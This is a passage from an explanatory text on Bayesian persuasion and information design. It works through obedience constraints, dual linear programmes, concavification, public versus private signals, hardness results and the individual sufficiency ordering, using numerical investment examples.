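In special classes of games, the sender can also make the intended outcome the only equilibrium. The 2013 paper studies infinitely many players whose best action is a linear function of their expectations of the state and the average action. Each player sees one private and one public signal, both with normally distributed noise. Within this class, each BCE is the unique equilibrium for some choice of the two noise levels.

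### What the theorem assumes

Bergemann and Morris assume finite numbers of receivers, actions, states and types, which is mostly a convenience that lets them write sums instead of integrals. Oyama allows countably many types, and Aumann remarks that his argument does not depend on his probability space being finite.

They also assume a common prior ψ. Aumann defends this assumption by arguing that differences between people's probabilities should come from differences in their information and experience. The merging argument works under a weaker assumption. If two firms held different priors over the states but agreed on how types and messages depend on the state, each firm's inequalities could use its own prior and the sums would work as before. If the firms disagreed about how the government generates its messages, there would be no single σ for the proof to use.

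The sender must be able to choose any information structure, including one that sends each receiver a private signal. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026), which studies how to steer users of a congested network, considers only recommendations because the sender has this freedom and can commit to its choice.

In *Games with Information Constraints*, Galperti and Perego show that obedient recommendations of definite actions can miss achievable outcomes when messages are not private. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal probabilities. A mediator can reproduce this by tossing a separate coin for each player and privately recommending the result. If each player also sees the other's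 recommendation, one of them always wants to disobey, so no obedient recommendation of definite actions exists, even though the players can reach the same outcome on their own. Galperti and Perego solve this by letting the mediator recommend randomised actions, and by requiring each player to obey even when he knows the recommendations that reach him through others.

The argument requires a single sender. Suppose a firm hears "invest" under the lopsided report, which puts its posterior at 2/3. A lobby group then sends it an independent report that is correct 60% of the time. If that report is "bad", the posterior falls to 0.571 and the firm stays out, although the lobby's report alone would never have changed its decision. The government could treat a fixed second report as part of the firm's type and design its recommendations around it. But a rival sender can change her report in response,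 so the two senders are playing a game.

Finally, the theorem assumes that information costs nothing to provide or use and that all receivers act once, at the same time. Two papers extend the equivalence to play over several periods. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) lets the mediator make new recommendations at each stage, and Koh's *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) applies Theorem 1 period by period.

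## How are the sender's achievable payoffs found?

Bergemann and Morris solve the sender's problem in two steps. They describe every BCE and then look for the one that the sender likes best. Her payoff v(a, θ) can depend on the receivers' actions and on the state, so a decision rule σ gives her the expected payoff

V(σ) = Σ v(a, θ) σ(a|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ),

summed over action profiles, types and states. Like the obedience inequalities, V is linear in σ, so the sender's problem is a linear programme.

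### The payoff triangle

Suppose the government earns 1 if the firm invests and 0 if it stays out. Its expected payoff is then the probability of investment, V = ½p_B + ½p_G. The firm's, as before, is U = ½(0.55p_G − p_B). Both formulas are linear, so they turn the investment triangle into another triangle, with corners at the payoffs from the three corner rules:

| report | p_B | p_G | government's payoff | firm's payoff |
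|---|---|---|---|---|
| no information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| full disclosure | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| partial report | 0.55 | 1 | 0.775 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so the government can get at most 0.775, and the worst report for it yields 0. The best corner may change if the objective is different. For example, a government that wants investment in the good state but dislikes it in the bad state would choose full disclosure.

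The firm's payoff can differ widely even when the government's is the same. The firm invests half the time under full disclosure, where it earns 0.275, and also under the consultant who is right four times in five, where it earns 0.12. The government could also keep the firm investing half the time but give it a payoff of zero, by recommending investment 64.5 per cent of the time in the good state and 35.5 per cent of the time in the bad one.

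Adding the two payoffs gives V + U = 0.775p_G. Every rule that always recommends investment in the good state therefore produces the same total, and raising p_B only transfers payoff from the firm to the government. The government would still choose the partial report if it weighted the firm's payoff less than its own, but it would disclose everything if it weighted the firm's payoff more.

### The dual

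With more states or receivers, nobody can draw the set of obedient rules and compare its corners. The dual of a linear programme gives another way to prove that a rule is the best one. For the single firm, the programme is to maximise ½p_B + ½p_G subject to

½x p_G − ½p_B ≥ 0,

with both probabilities between 0 and 1. The obedience condition for "do not invest" never binds in this example, so we can leave it out.

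The left-hand side of the constraint is the firm's payoff U. Choose any number y ≥ 0, called a multiplier. Since U is at least zero for every obedient rule, adding yU to the government's payoff cannot lower it:

V ≤ V + yU = ½(1 − y)p_B + ½(1 + xy)p_G.

No probability exceeds 1, so the right-hand side is at most ½(1 − y) + ½(1 + xy) if y ≤ 1, and at most ½(1 + xy) if y ≥ 1. Each y therefore gives an upper bound on what the government can achieve. With x = 0.55, the bound is 1 at y = 0; 0.8875 at y = 0.5; 0.775 at y = 1; and 1.05 at y = 2.

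The dual problem is to find the lowest ceiling. The ceiling falls as y rises to 1, because x is less than 1, and then rises. Its lowest value is therefore ½(1 + x), or 0.775, at y = 1. The partial report reaches this ceiling, so no other report can do better.

The multiplier measures how much the government would gain if obedience were slightly easier to satisfy. Suppose an outside body subsidises investment by an amount worth 0.01 to the firm on average. The government can then raise p_B from 0.55 to 0.57 before the firm stops complying, which raises the probability of investment from 0.775 to 0.785. The government also gains 0.01, because it gains 1 from each extra investment in the bad state and the firm loses 1. If the firm lost 2 instead, the same subsidy would produce half as much extra investment and the multiplier would be ½. In the original example, the multiplier stays at 1 until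 the subsidy is worth 0.225 on average, when the firm always invests.

The dual also assigns a value to each state. At y = 1, the ceiling is 1.55 times the prior probability of the good state, and the bad state adds nothing. The government cannot induce any investment with the bad state alone, but each unit of probability on the good state supports one unit of investment in that state and 0.55 units in the bad one.

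### Concavification

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the same problem with a graph, using a method that goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games. The graph has the firm's posterior μ on the horizontal axis and the government's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.645 and 1 otherwise.

A report splits the prior into posteriors that average to it. With two posteriors, the government's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining their points on the graph. When the prior is 0.5, full disclosure joins (0, 0) to (1, 1) and gives a payoff of 0.5. The line from (0, 0) to (0.645, 1) is steeper, with slope 1.55, and gives a payoff of 0.775.

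For a given prior, the best line between points of the graph is the one that is highest at that prior. Drawing the best line for every prior gives the smallest concave function on or above the graph, which is why the method is called concavification. In this example the function rises with slope 1.55 until the prior reaches 0.645 and is flat at 1 after that. If the prior were 0.3, the best report would produce investment 46.5 per cent of the time. If it were above 0.645, the firm would invest anyway and the government would gain nothing from a report. The slope of 1.55 equals the dual variable for the good state, because the lowest line on or above the graph, which the dual finds, is the same as the highest line between its points.

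The graph also shows the best report, which leaves the firm with a posterior of 0.645 in 77.5 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest.

With three states, beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, which is harder to draw but sometimes still usable. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely states, A, B and C. Each voter gets 1 from the sender's candidate in one state, a different one for each voter, and −1 in the other two. The rival candidate always gives each voter −¼. A voter therefore supports the sender's candidate if he assigns his favourable state a probability of at least 3/8. With no information, each voter assigns it 1/3, so nobody supports the candidate, and with full disclosure only one voter does.

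The sender does better by publicly announcing one state that is false, chosen at random from the two false ones. After "not A", everyone puts ½ on B and ½ on C, and the two voters who favour those states support the candidate, so the candidate always gets two of the three votes. In the belief triangle, the three announcements lead to the midpoints of the sides, which average to the prior at the centre. The sender can never win all three votes, because A, B and C would each need a probability of at least 3/8, and these add up to more than 1.

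### Where each method helps

Concavification works best with one receiver and few states, where a graph shows when the sender gains and how her gain changes with the prior. It requires only her payoff at each posterior, so the number of actions that lead to that payoff does not matter.

With several receivers, a posterior over the states is not enough, because each receiver also needs beliefs about what the others believe. Bergemann and Morris note that Mathevet, Perego and Taneva have extended the method to this case, but the extension replaces the points on the graph with sets of belief hierarchies. The linear programme avoids these hierarchies because it needs only the probability of each action profile in each state.

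Even with one receiver, the graph may be of little use. Bergemann and Morris, working with Benjamin Brooks, used linear programming to find what a monopolist could earn under every possible division of its customers into groups. They write that the answer must correspond to a concavification but is very hard to visualise or prove that way. The three economists' proofs about auctions use neither method, although they got ideas for what to prove from computed solutions of linear programmes.

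Extra constraints also affect the two methods differently. Suppose the firm can read only one report, and its own consultant's report is worth 0.12 to the firm. The government must then offer a report worth at least 0.12. In the linear programme this adds the constraint U ≥ 0.12, which cuts the bottom off the payoff triangle. The government's best remaining point has p_G = 1 and p_B = 0.31, and gives it a payoff of 0.775 − 0.12 = 0.655.

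Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, study a version of this problem in which a judge can listen either to the prosecutor or to his own source. They adapt concavification by adding each constraint, times a multiplier, to the sender's payoff and concavifying the sum. Without extra constraints, a best report needs no more posteriors than there are states. With K constraints and N states, the sender may need up to N + K posteriors, because several reports can tie at the right multiplier and sometimes only a mixture of them satisfies the constraint. In the judge's case, as in the firm's, two posteriors are still enough. The government's best report leaves the firm's posterior at either 0 or 1/1.31 (about 0.763).

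### Two firms that affect each other

In the earlier example of two firms whose payoffs each change by ε when both invest, the government wants to maximise the sum of the firms' probabilities of investing. Bergemann and Morris consider only rules that treat the firms alike. This doesn't lower the maximum, because if a rule treats the firms differently, swapping their names gives an equally good rule, and averaging the two gives one that is just as good and treats the firms alike.

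Let p_B and p_G be each firm's probability of investing in the bad and the good state, and let r_B and r_G be the probabilities that both invest. In either state, r cannot be more than p, which is its value when the firms always act together. It also cannot be less than 2p − 1, or less than zero. A firm that hears "invest" complies if

x p_G − p_B + ε(r_B + r_G) ≥ 0.

For small ε, the government always recommends investment to both firms in the good state, so p_G = r_G = 1. The condition becomes p_B ≤ x + ε + εr_B. The government's payoff does not depend on r_B, but r_B affects how large p_B can be.

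If ε is positive, the government wants r_B to be as large as possible, so it sets r_B = p_B. Solving for p_B gives

p_B = (x + ε)/(1 − ε).

The firms now always receive the same recommendation, so a public announcement is enough. With ε = 0.05, p_B is 0.6/0.95 = 0.632. If the government instead correlated the two recommendations as little as it could, r_B would be 2p_B − 1 and p_B would fall to x/(1 − 2ε) = 0.611. The firms would collect the bonus for joint investment less often in the bad state, so they would follow recommendations to invest there only if the government made them less often.

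If ε is negative, joint investment costs the firms something and the government wants r_B to be as small as possible. When it can set r_B = 0, the result is

p_B = x + ε.

With ε = −0.05, this gives 0.500, compared with 0.5/1.05 = 0.476 for a public announcement. In the good state the government recommends investment to both firms. In the bad state it tosses a coin to pick one firm and recommends investment only to that firm. A firm that hears "invest" puts probability 2/3 on the good state, where it earns 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, and 1/3 on the bad state, where it loses 1. Its expected payoff is zero, so it is just willing to invest. The recommendations must be private, because a firm that saw both would learn that the state was bad whenever they differed.

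The formula p_B = x + ε holds only if x + ε is at most ½. If each firm invested more than half the time in the bad state, the two would sometimes have to invest together. Bergemann and Morris print the reverse condition, |ε| ≤ x − ½, which would make their probability that neither firm invests, 1 − 2x − 2ε, negative unless |ε| = x − ½. That equality holds at ε = −0.05 and x = 0.55, so the numbers above are correct. With the same x and a weaker rivalry, such as ε = −0.02, the best p_B is x/(1 − 2ε) = 0.529.

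The table shows p_B and, in brackets, each firm's overall probability of investing:

| ε | same recommendation to both | least correlated recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.632 (0.816) | 0.611 (0.806) |
| 0 | 0.550 (0.775) | 0.550 (0.775) |
| −0.05 | 0.476 (0.738) | 0.500 (0.750) |

The choice between public and private signals changes investment by only about one percentage point here, because ε is small compared with the other payoffs. When ε is at least 0.225, the government doesn't need to give the firms any information, because each firm is willing to invest on the prior alone if it expects the other to invest too. All these figures assume that the firms play the equilibrium the government prefers.

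### Reasons for wanting correlation

In this example the government does not care whether the firms invest together. It correlates their actions, or avoids doing so, only to make its recommendations easier to obey. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental reason for wanting correlation. A sender has an intrinsic reason if her own payoff depends on the combination of actions.

Suppose the government wants at least one of the two firms to invest. With ε = 0.05, the best public announcement keeps both firms out 36.8 per cent of the time in the bad state, so at least one firm invests in 81.6 per cent of all cases. Under the least correlated rule, at least one firm always invests, and each firm's probability of investing is only a percentage point lower than under the public announcement. Here the government's intrinsic reason to care about correlation favours private signals, although its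 instrumental reason favours a public announcement.

A sender who wants only to help the receivers can still have purely instrumental reasons to withhold information. If ε = 0 and each firm earns an extra z whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself, the spillover does not affect either firm's decision, because neither controls the other's choice. But a government that wants to maximise the firms' total payoff now values investment in both states. With z = 2, each firm earns 0.275 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.275 under full disclosure and 2 × 0.775 = 1.55 under the partial report, so both are better off with less information. This cannot happen with a single receiver whose interests the sender shares, because more information cannot make his choice worse.

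In a case that Bergemann and Morris take from Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, a manager cares only about a worker's effort, and the worker wants to match what his supervisor does. The manager correlates their information because the supervisor's behaviour then helps to persuade the worker. Competing producers would like accurate information about demand, but each would also like to produce more when the others produce less. For some parameters, total profits are highest when each producer gets a separate noisy signal.

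Drivers on a congested road are also rivals in this sense. Earlier work found that public information, such as road signs, leads them to use the network inefficiently. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) studies a planner who instead sends private route recommendations to drivers' devices. For a class of networks where delays grow linearly with traffic, it gives the exact conditions under which obedient recommendations can produce the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time.

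Hierarchies, in which some receivers see what others are told, lie between fully private and fully public signals. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, gives an example with three buyers, two equally likely states and a seller who needs at least two of them to buy. The first buyer will buy if he gives the good state a probability of at least 1/2, and the other two need at least 2/3. If the signals are private, the seller tells the first buyer nothing and uses the coin rule from the investment example on the other two. She then always gets at least the two purchases she needs.

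If the first buyer can read the messages to the other two, the coin rule reveals the state to him. In the bad state he sees that the messages differ and does not buy, so the seller succeeds only half the time. Sending everyone the same message would raise this to 3/4, and the best scheme for this hierarchy reaches 5/6. If the second buyer can also read the third's messages, the seller's best scheme succeeds 3/4 of the time.

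### How the programme grows

With n receivers who each have two actions, a decision rule specifies a probability for each of the 2^n action profiles in every state. With two states, that means 8 probabilities for two firms but 2^51, more than two quadrillion, for 50 firms. If signals are private and the firms have no types, the 50-firm problem has only 102 constraints: two obedience conditions for each firm, and one condition for each state that its probabilities add up to 1. By a standard result in linear programming, some best rule then has at most 102 positive probabilities, but it is difficult to find which of the 2^51 are positive.

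The dual has 102 unknowns: a multiplier for each obedience condition and a value for each state. For every action profile, a state's value must be at least the sender's payoff from that profile in that state plus the receivers' gains from obeying, each weighted by its multiplier. To solve the dual, an algorithm has to find the profile that makes this sum largest for each state without trying them all.

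The difficulty of the maximisation depends on the sender's payoff. If her payoff is the sum of a value for each firm that invests, and the firms do not affect each other, the algorithm can decide firm by firm. If only the number of investing firms matters to her, it can sort the firms and compare 51 totals. The algorithm can also maximise efficiently when her payoff is supermodular, meaning each extra investor is worth more to her than the last. With a submodular payoff, where each extra investor is worth less, the maximisation is hard in general.

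The maximisation is further complicated when receivers affect one another, because each receiver's gain from obeying then depends on what the others do. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) studies users who each choose one of several congestible resources. Finding the best profile for the dual is hard in this setting. This suggests that the best private signals are also hard to compute, but the paper leaves that question open.

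Public signals require a different programme, because every receiver must be willing to act after seeing the whole list of recommendations. In Castiglioni and colleagues' formulation, the numbers of variables and constraints are both exponential. With few states, the sender can avoid this programme because all receivers share one posterior. For example, with two states and 50 firms, the firms' thresholds cut the line of posteriors into at most 51 intervals, and the sender can concavify over those. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) proves that, for any fixed number of states, an algorithm can find the best public signal in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds for any sender payoff, provided that receivers do not affect each other.

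With many states the comparison reverses. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, find that private signals are largely tractable to optimise, while public signals are hard to optimise even when the sender's payoff is a sum of separate values, one for each receiver. They also show that the best private scheme can give the sender many times the payoff of the best public one, and that this ratio can grow with the size of the problem.

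### What the hardness results assume

All known hardness results for these problems are conditional. Each shows that a fast algorithm would contradict an assumption about computation, and one of those assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

Most of the results assume only that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. This is unproven, but almost all specialists expect it to hold. Dughmi and Xu use it to show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best public payoff. Babichenko and Barman use the same assumption to show that, with private signals and even with only two states, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff for every submodular sender. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) considers a sender who is unsure of the receivers' payoffs and earns 1 if at least two of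 them take the action she wants. Guaranteeing any fixed share of her best payoff, however small, is then NP-hard.

Zabarnyi also assumes P ≠ NP. A supermodular sender's best private signals are easy to compute, but if the receivers form chains of three, in which each one sees everything that those below him see, polynomial-time algorithms can no longer get arbitrarily close to the best payoff. If the sender cares only about how many receivers act, she can still find the exact optimum in polynomial time, as long as no receiver's messages are seen by two others who cannot see each other's.

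Other results assume that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in an otherwise random network. Dughmi (2014), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, uses this assumption to show that choosing information is hard for a sender who wants one player in a two-player zero-sum game to do well. The difficulty comes from choosing the information, since computing an equilibrium of such a game is easy. *Signaling in Quasipolynomial time* (2014) complements this result with approximation algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

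The third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Aviad Rubinstein used the hypothesis in 2015 to show that finding approximately optimal signals in zero-sum games takes at least quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N) for a problem of size N. Castiglioni and colleagues used it to prove a similar lower bound for public signals to voters choosing between two candidates, even if the voters will accept a small loss from following a recommendation.

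In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model found independently. These algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis, which both lower bounds assumed, so neither bound is established any longer. The quasi-polynomial algorithm that Castiglioni and colleagues give for the voting problem still works because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but their proof that no algorithm is much faster no longer holds.

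The problems may be as hard as before. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The new algorithms also have no practical effect on problems of realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search for every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

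Much of the two results would still hold under a weaker hypothesis. A bound of N^(log N) follows from an exponential bound for 3-SAT if the proof turns a formula with n variables into a signalling problem of size about 2^√n. A polynomial-time algorithm for signalling would then solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps, up to smaller factors in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than that, because its exponent is n multiplied by log log n/√(log n), a factor that shrinks very slowly as n grows. If 3-SAT takes substantially more than 2^√n steps, there is still reason to think that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these two signalling problems.

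## What changes when receivers already know something?

The government's best payoff of 0.775 assumes that the firm knows only the prior until it hears from the government. Most receivers know more. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a bank regulator who cannot suppress the newspapers and public reports that depositors read, but who knows what is in them and can take this into account when deciding what to release. Such a regulator is an omniscient sender. A sender who cannot see the receivers' types, meaning what they already know, has fewer decision rules to choose from.

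### One firm with a report of its own

Suppose the firm commissions a report that reads g ("good") or b ("bad") and is correct with probability q in either state, where q is more than ½. This reading is the firm's type. A decision rule now consists of four numbers, such as p_Bg, the probability that the government recommends investment when the state is bad and the firm's report reads g. Each type has its own obedience conditions. After cancelling the prior of ½, they are:

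- type g, "invest": q x p_Gg − (1 − q) p_Bg ≥ 0
- type g, "do not invest": q x (1 − p_Gg) − (1 − q)(1 − p_Bg) ≤ 0
- type b, "invest": (1 − q) x p_Gb − q p_Bb ≥ 0
- type b, "do not invest": (1 − q) x (1 − p_Gb) − q (1 − p_Bb) ≤ 0

Summing out the types gives the outcome:

p_G = q p_Gg + (1 − q) p_Gb and p_B = (1 − q) p_Bg + q p_Bb.

To make p_B as high as possible, the government always recommends investment in the good state, which makes the recommendation as convincing as it can be. Type b then complies as long as q p_Bb is at most (1 − q)x. Type g complies as long as (1 − q) p_Bg is at most qx, and this quantity cannot exceed 1 − q in any case, because p_Bg is a probability. Adding the two types gives

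highest p_B = (1 − q)x + min{qx, 1 − q} = min{x, (1 − q)(1 + x)}.

A rival who wants the firm to stay out has to work only on type g, since type b stays out unprompted. If she never recommends investment in the bad state or to type b, the second condition becomes q p_Gg ≥ q − (1 − q)/x. The lowest p_G is therefore q − (1 − q)/x if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With x = 0.55 the results are:

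| q | highest p_B | lowest p_G | government's best payoff | firm's payoff under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.733 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.436 | 0.655 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.718 | 0.578 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.275 |

At q = 0.8, the government recommends investment to type g in both states, which gives this type no new information. It recommends investment to type b whenever the state is good and 13.75 per cent of the time when it is bad. That recommendation raises type b's probability of the good state from 0.2 to 0.645, the threshold for investing. The firm invests 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it had only its own report. The rival would give type b no new information and tell type g to stay out whenever the state is bad and 45 per cent of the time when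 it is good. That would cut investment to 21.8 per cent.

Both bounds come from a single inequality. The second condition in the list is the same as q x p_Gg − (1 − q) p_Bg ≥ qx − (1 − q). Adding the third condition to it gives

x p_G − p_B ≥ qx − (1 − q).

The left-hand side is twice the firm's payoff from following the rule, and the right-hand side is twice what it would earn by investing whenever its own report is g. If investing on g has a negative payoff, the firm ignores its report, and the right-hand side becomes zero. So an outcome is obedient exactly when the firm does at least as well as it would using only its own report. This holds for any report the firm might have, as long as there are two states and two actions. The firm's own report is worth 0.12 both at q = 0.8 and when the firm can read only one of two reports, so the government can get the same payoff, 0.655, in both cases.

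As q rises, the sloping edge of the investment triangle shifts towards the corner (0, 1) without changing its slope, until only that corner is left at q = 1. Bergemann and Morris find that the set also shrinks for two firms that each gain 0.3 from investing together, though its edge then has a kink.

### Why a weak report costs the government nothing

The first two rows of the table are identical. A 60 per cent report moves the firm's posterior to 0.6 or 0.4, and the firm stays out either way, so the report is worth nothing to it.

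The government can offset such a report exactly, but only if it sees the report. It always recommends investment in the good state, and in the bad state it does so 82.5 per cent of the time to type g and 36.7 per cent of the time to type b. A recommendation to invest brings either type's posterior to the threshold. Since 40 per cent of firms in the bad state are of type g, the overall p_B is 0.4 × 0.825 + 0.6 × 0.367 = 0.55, the same as for an uninformed firm.

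The concavification graph also shows this. A 60 per cent report moves the firm's starting belief to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, and both are on the rising straight part of the graph. The government's best payoffs there are 0.93 and 0.62, which average 0.775. An 80 per cent report moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, where the best payoffs are 1 and 0.31, which average 0.655. At 0.8 the firm is more confident than it needs to be to invest, and the government gains nothing from the extra confidence.

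The 60 per cent report is harmless to the government only for payoffs like these. If x were 0.9, the threshold would be 0.526, so the firm would act on a good reading, and the report would lower the highest p_B from 0.9 to 0.76.

### Blackwell's order for one receiver

A report with a higher q is clearly better, but most pairs of reports do not differ in a single number. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1951 and 1953 when one report is more informative than another. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, restate his definition and theorem. A structure S′ is a garbling of S if someone who sees only the signal from S could produce the signal from S′ by adding noise:

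π′(t′|θ) = Σ_t κ(t′|t) π(t|θ).

Here κ(t′|t) is the probability of replacing signal t with t′, and it must not depend on the state. For example, if a report is right 90 per cent of the time and its reading is flipped with probability 0.25, the result is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So a 70 per cent report is a garbling of a 90 per cent report. The reverse is impossible because flipping the reading of a 70 per cent report can't make it more accurate.

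Some reports cannot be ranked. The lopsided report leaves the firm with a posterior of 2/3 or 0. A cautious report, which always reads "bad" in the bad state and reads "bad" half the time in the good state, leaves it with a posterior of 1 or 1/3. Adding noise to a report averages its posteriors, so it cannot turn 2/3 into 1 or 1/3 into 0, and neither report is a garbling of the other.

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling to usefulness. S′ is a garbling of S exactly when a person who sees S can do at least as well as with S′ in every decision problem. Bergemann and Morris express usefulness through the set of joint distributions of states and actions that a person can produce by acting on his signal, whether or not those actions are in his interest. They add a comparison based on incentives, and for one receiver the three turn out to be equivalent:

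- Statistical order: S′ is a garbling of S.
- Feasibility order: in every decision problem, a receiver with S can produce every outcome that he could produce with S′.
- Incentive order: in every decision problem, the BCE outcomes for a receiver who holds S are all BCE outcomes for a receiver who holds S′.

Better information enlarges the set of decision rules a receiver could follow on his own and shrinks the set a sender can get him to follow, so the feasibility and incentive orders run in opposite directions.

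The incentive order has to cover every decision problem because which of the two unranked reports leaves the government better off depends on the firm's payoffs. With x = 0.55, the cautious report is worth 0.1375 to the firm and the lopsided one 0.025. The government can get at most 0.638 if the firm already has the cautious report and 0.75 if it has the lopsided one. If investing in the good state paid 3 instead, a firm with the cautious report would invest after either reading, and the government would get 1. A firm with the lopsided report would still stay out whenever it read "bad", and the government would get 0.75.

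### Why better information shrinks the sender's set

The omniscient government can turn a 70 per cent report into a 90 per cent one, because it knows both the state and the firm's report. Suppose the report is "good". The government warns the firm that the report is suspect with probability 0.75 if the state is bad and 0.036 if it is good. A firm that receives the warning puts probability 0.1 on the good state, and a firm that does not puts 0.9 on it. If the report is "bad", the government does the same with the states exchanged. The firm now has the beliefs that a 90 per cent report would have given it, so the government can use any rule that would have worked on a firm with such a report. It cannot turn a 90 per cent report into a 70 per cent one, because it cannot make a firm forget what it knows.

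The general proof uses the same steps. Let σ be an obedient rule for a receiver who holds S, and let S′ be a garbling of S. For a receiver who holds t′ in state θ, the sender secretly draws a signal t with the probability that t has, given t′ and θ, and then recommends an action as σ would for t:

σ′(a|t′, θ) = Σ_t P(t|t′, θ) σ(a|t, θ).

If the receiver could see t, he would follow the recommendation, because σ is obedient and t′, a noisy copy of t, would tell him nothing more. He sees only t′, but following the recommendation is best for every t he might have, so it is also best on average. This is the merging argument behind the recommendation theorem.

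An omniscient sender who can choose the equilibrium never gains when her receivers start with better information, whatever her objective, because she could always have supplied that information herself.

### Individual sufficiency

With several receivers, what each knows about the others matters too, so Bergemann and Morris replace garbling with individual sufficiency. The definition uses a combined information structure, in which each player i sees a pair of signals, t_i from S and t_i′ from S′. If we look only at the first signals, their joint distribution with the state must be the one in S, and the second signals must likewise reproduce S′. There are many combined structures, because the definition leaves open how the two sets of signals are correlated with each other. S is individually sufficient for S′ if, in at least one of them, every player i satisfies

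P(t_i′ | t_i, t_−i, θ) = P(t_i′ | t_i).

In words, once player i knows t_i, his other signal t_i′ gives him no further information about the state or the other players' signals in S. With one player, the definition reduces to Blackwell's.

Suppose two firms each hold a 90 per cent report, and each firm flips its report with probability 0.25 to produce a noisier one. The two firms' flips could be independent, identical, or identical in the good state and independent in the bad state. In all three cases the 90 per cent reports are individually sufficient for the noisier ones, because each firm's report is flipped with probability 0.25 whatever the state and whatever the other firm has seen. Individual sufficiency restricts the noise in each player's report, but not the correlation between players' noise.

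The main theorem of Bergemann and Morris (2016) is that S is individually sufficient for S′ if and only if, in every basic game, every BCE outcome under S is also a BCE outcome under S′. The "only if" half follows from the same simulation argument. The sender gives each player a simulated t_i and then applies the rule that is obedient under S. Individual sufficiency guarantees that t_i′ adds nothing to what the player learns from t_i and the recommendation. The "if" half means that when S is not individually sufficient for S′, some game has an outcome that an obedient rule can produce when players hold S but not when they hold S′.

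### Why joint information is the wrong measure

Players' combined information can reveal the state even when neither player learns anything about it alone. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with four equally likely cases, numbered 1 to 4. One player learns whether the case is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. The state is good in cases 1 and 4 and bad in cases 2 and 3. Each player still puts probability ½ on the good state whatever he learns, but the two would know the state for certain if they shared their information.

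Give this information to two firms that do not affect each other, and compare it with three alternatives:

| what the firms hold | joint information | government's best payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0.775 |
| the two halves of Liang's example | reveals the state | 0.775 |
| separate 80 per cent reports | partial | 0.655 |
| the state itself, told to both | reveals the state | 0.5 |

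The government can treat firms that hold the two halves exactly as it treats firms that know nothing, because neither firm can use its half to judge a recommendation. Having no information is individually sufficient for having the two halves, since each firm could produce its own half by tossing a fair coin. By the theorem, the two structures have the same BCE outcomes in every game. They still differ when the firms pool their information, because only the two halves together are informative about the state.

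The comparison also fails in the other direction. Together, the two halves reveal everything that a pair of 80 per cent reports could, but they are not individually sufficient for those reports, and the reports constrain the government more. The halves would matter if the firms could talk to each other before acting, but the model does not allow this.

The two halves are redundant in the sense of Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985), because a firm with either reading has the same belief about the state, the same belief about the other firm's belief, and so on. Bergemann and Morris show that two structures are individually sufficient for each other exactly when they differ only in such redundancies. More generally, if S is individually sufficient for S′, we can get from S′ to S by giving the players extra information and removing redundancies.

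### Testing what firms know

The theorem implies that if firms have at least the information in some baseline structure, their observed behaviour must be a BCE outcome for that baseline. Suppose that a firm invests 80 per cent of the time in good conditions and 40 per cent of the time in bad ones. Then x p_G − p_B is 0.04. It would be at least 0.24 if the firm had an 80 per cent report, so the firm did not have one.

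Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, turn this into a statistical test and apply it to US airlines. An airline's hub, the airport where it concentrates its flights, is known to lower its costs and attract passengers. They test whether hub airlines also know more about their competitors' prospects. Their baseline gives the hub airline full knowledge of every competitor's profitability, while the competitors know only their own. They sort 1,810 routes from the first quarter of 2019 into 16 types of market and test the hypothesis that the airlines know at least this much. They reject it in 2 types under the most conservative correction for multiple tests and in 7 under a less conservative one. All the rejections are in large markets or in those where the hub airline has a strong presence. In the other types, the data are compatible with the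 baseline, but this doesn't show that hub airlines have the advantage, because less informed airlines could have made the same choices.

### When information makes players worse off

A single decision maker cannot lose by learning more, because he can ignore what he learns. In a game, learning more can hurt him, because others may know that he has learned it and change what they do.

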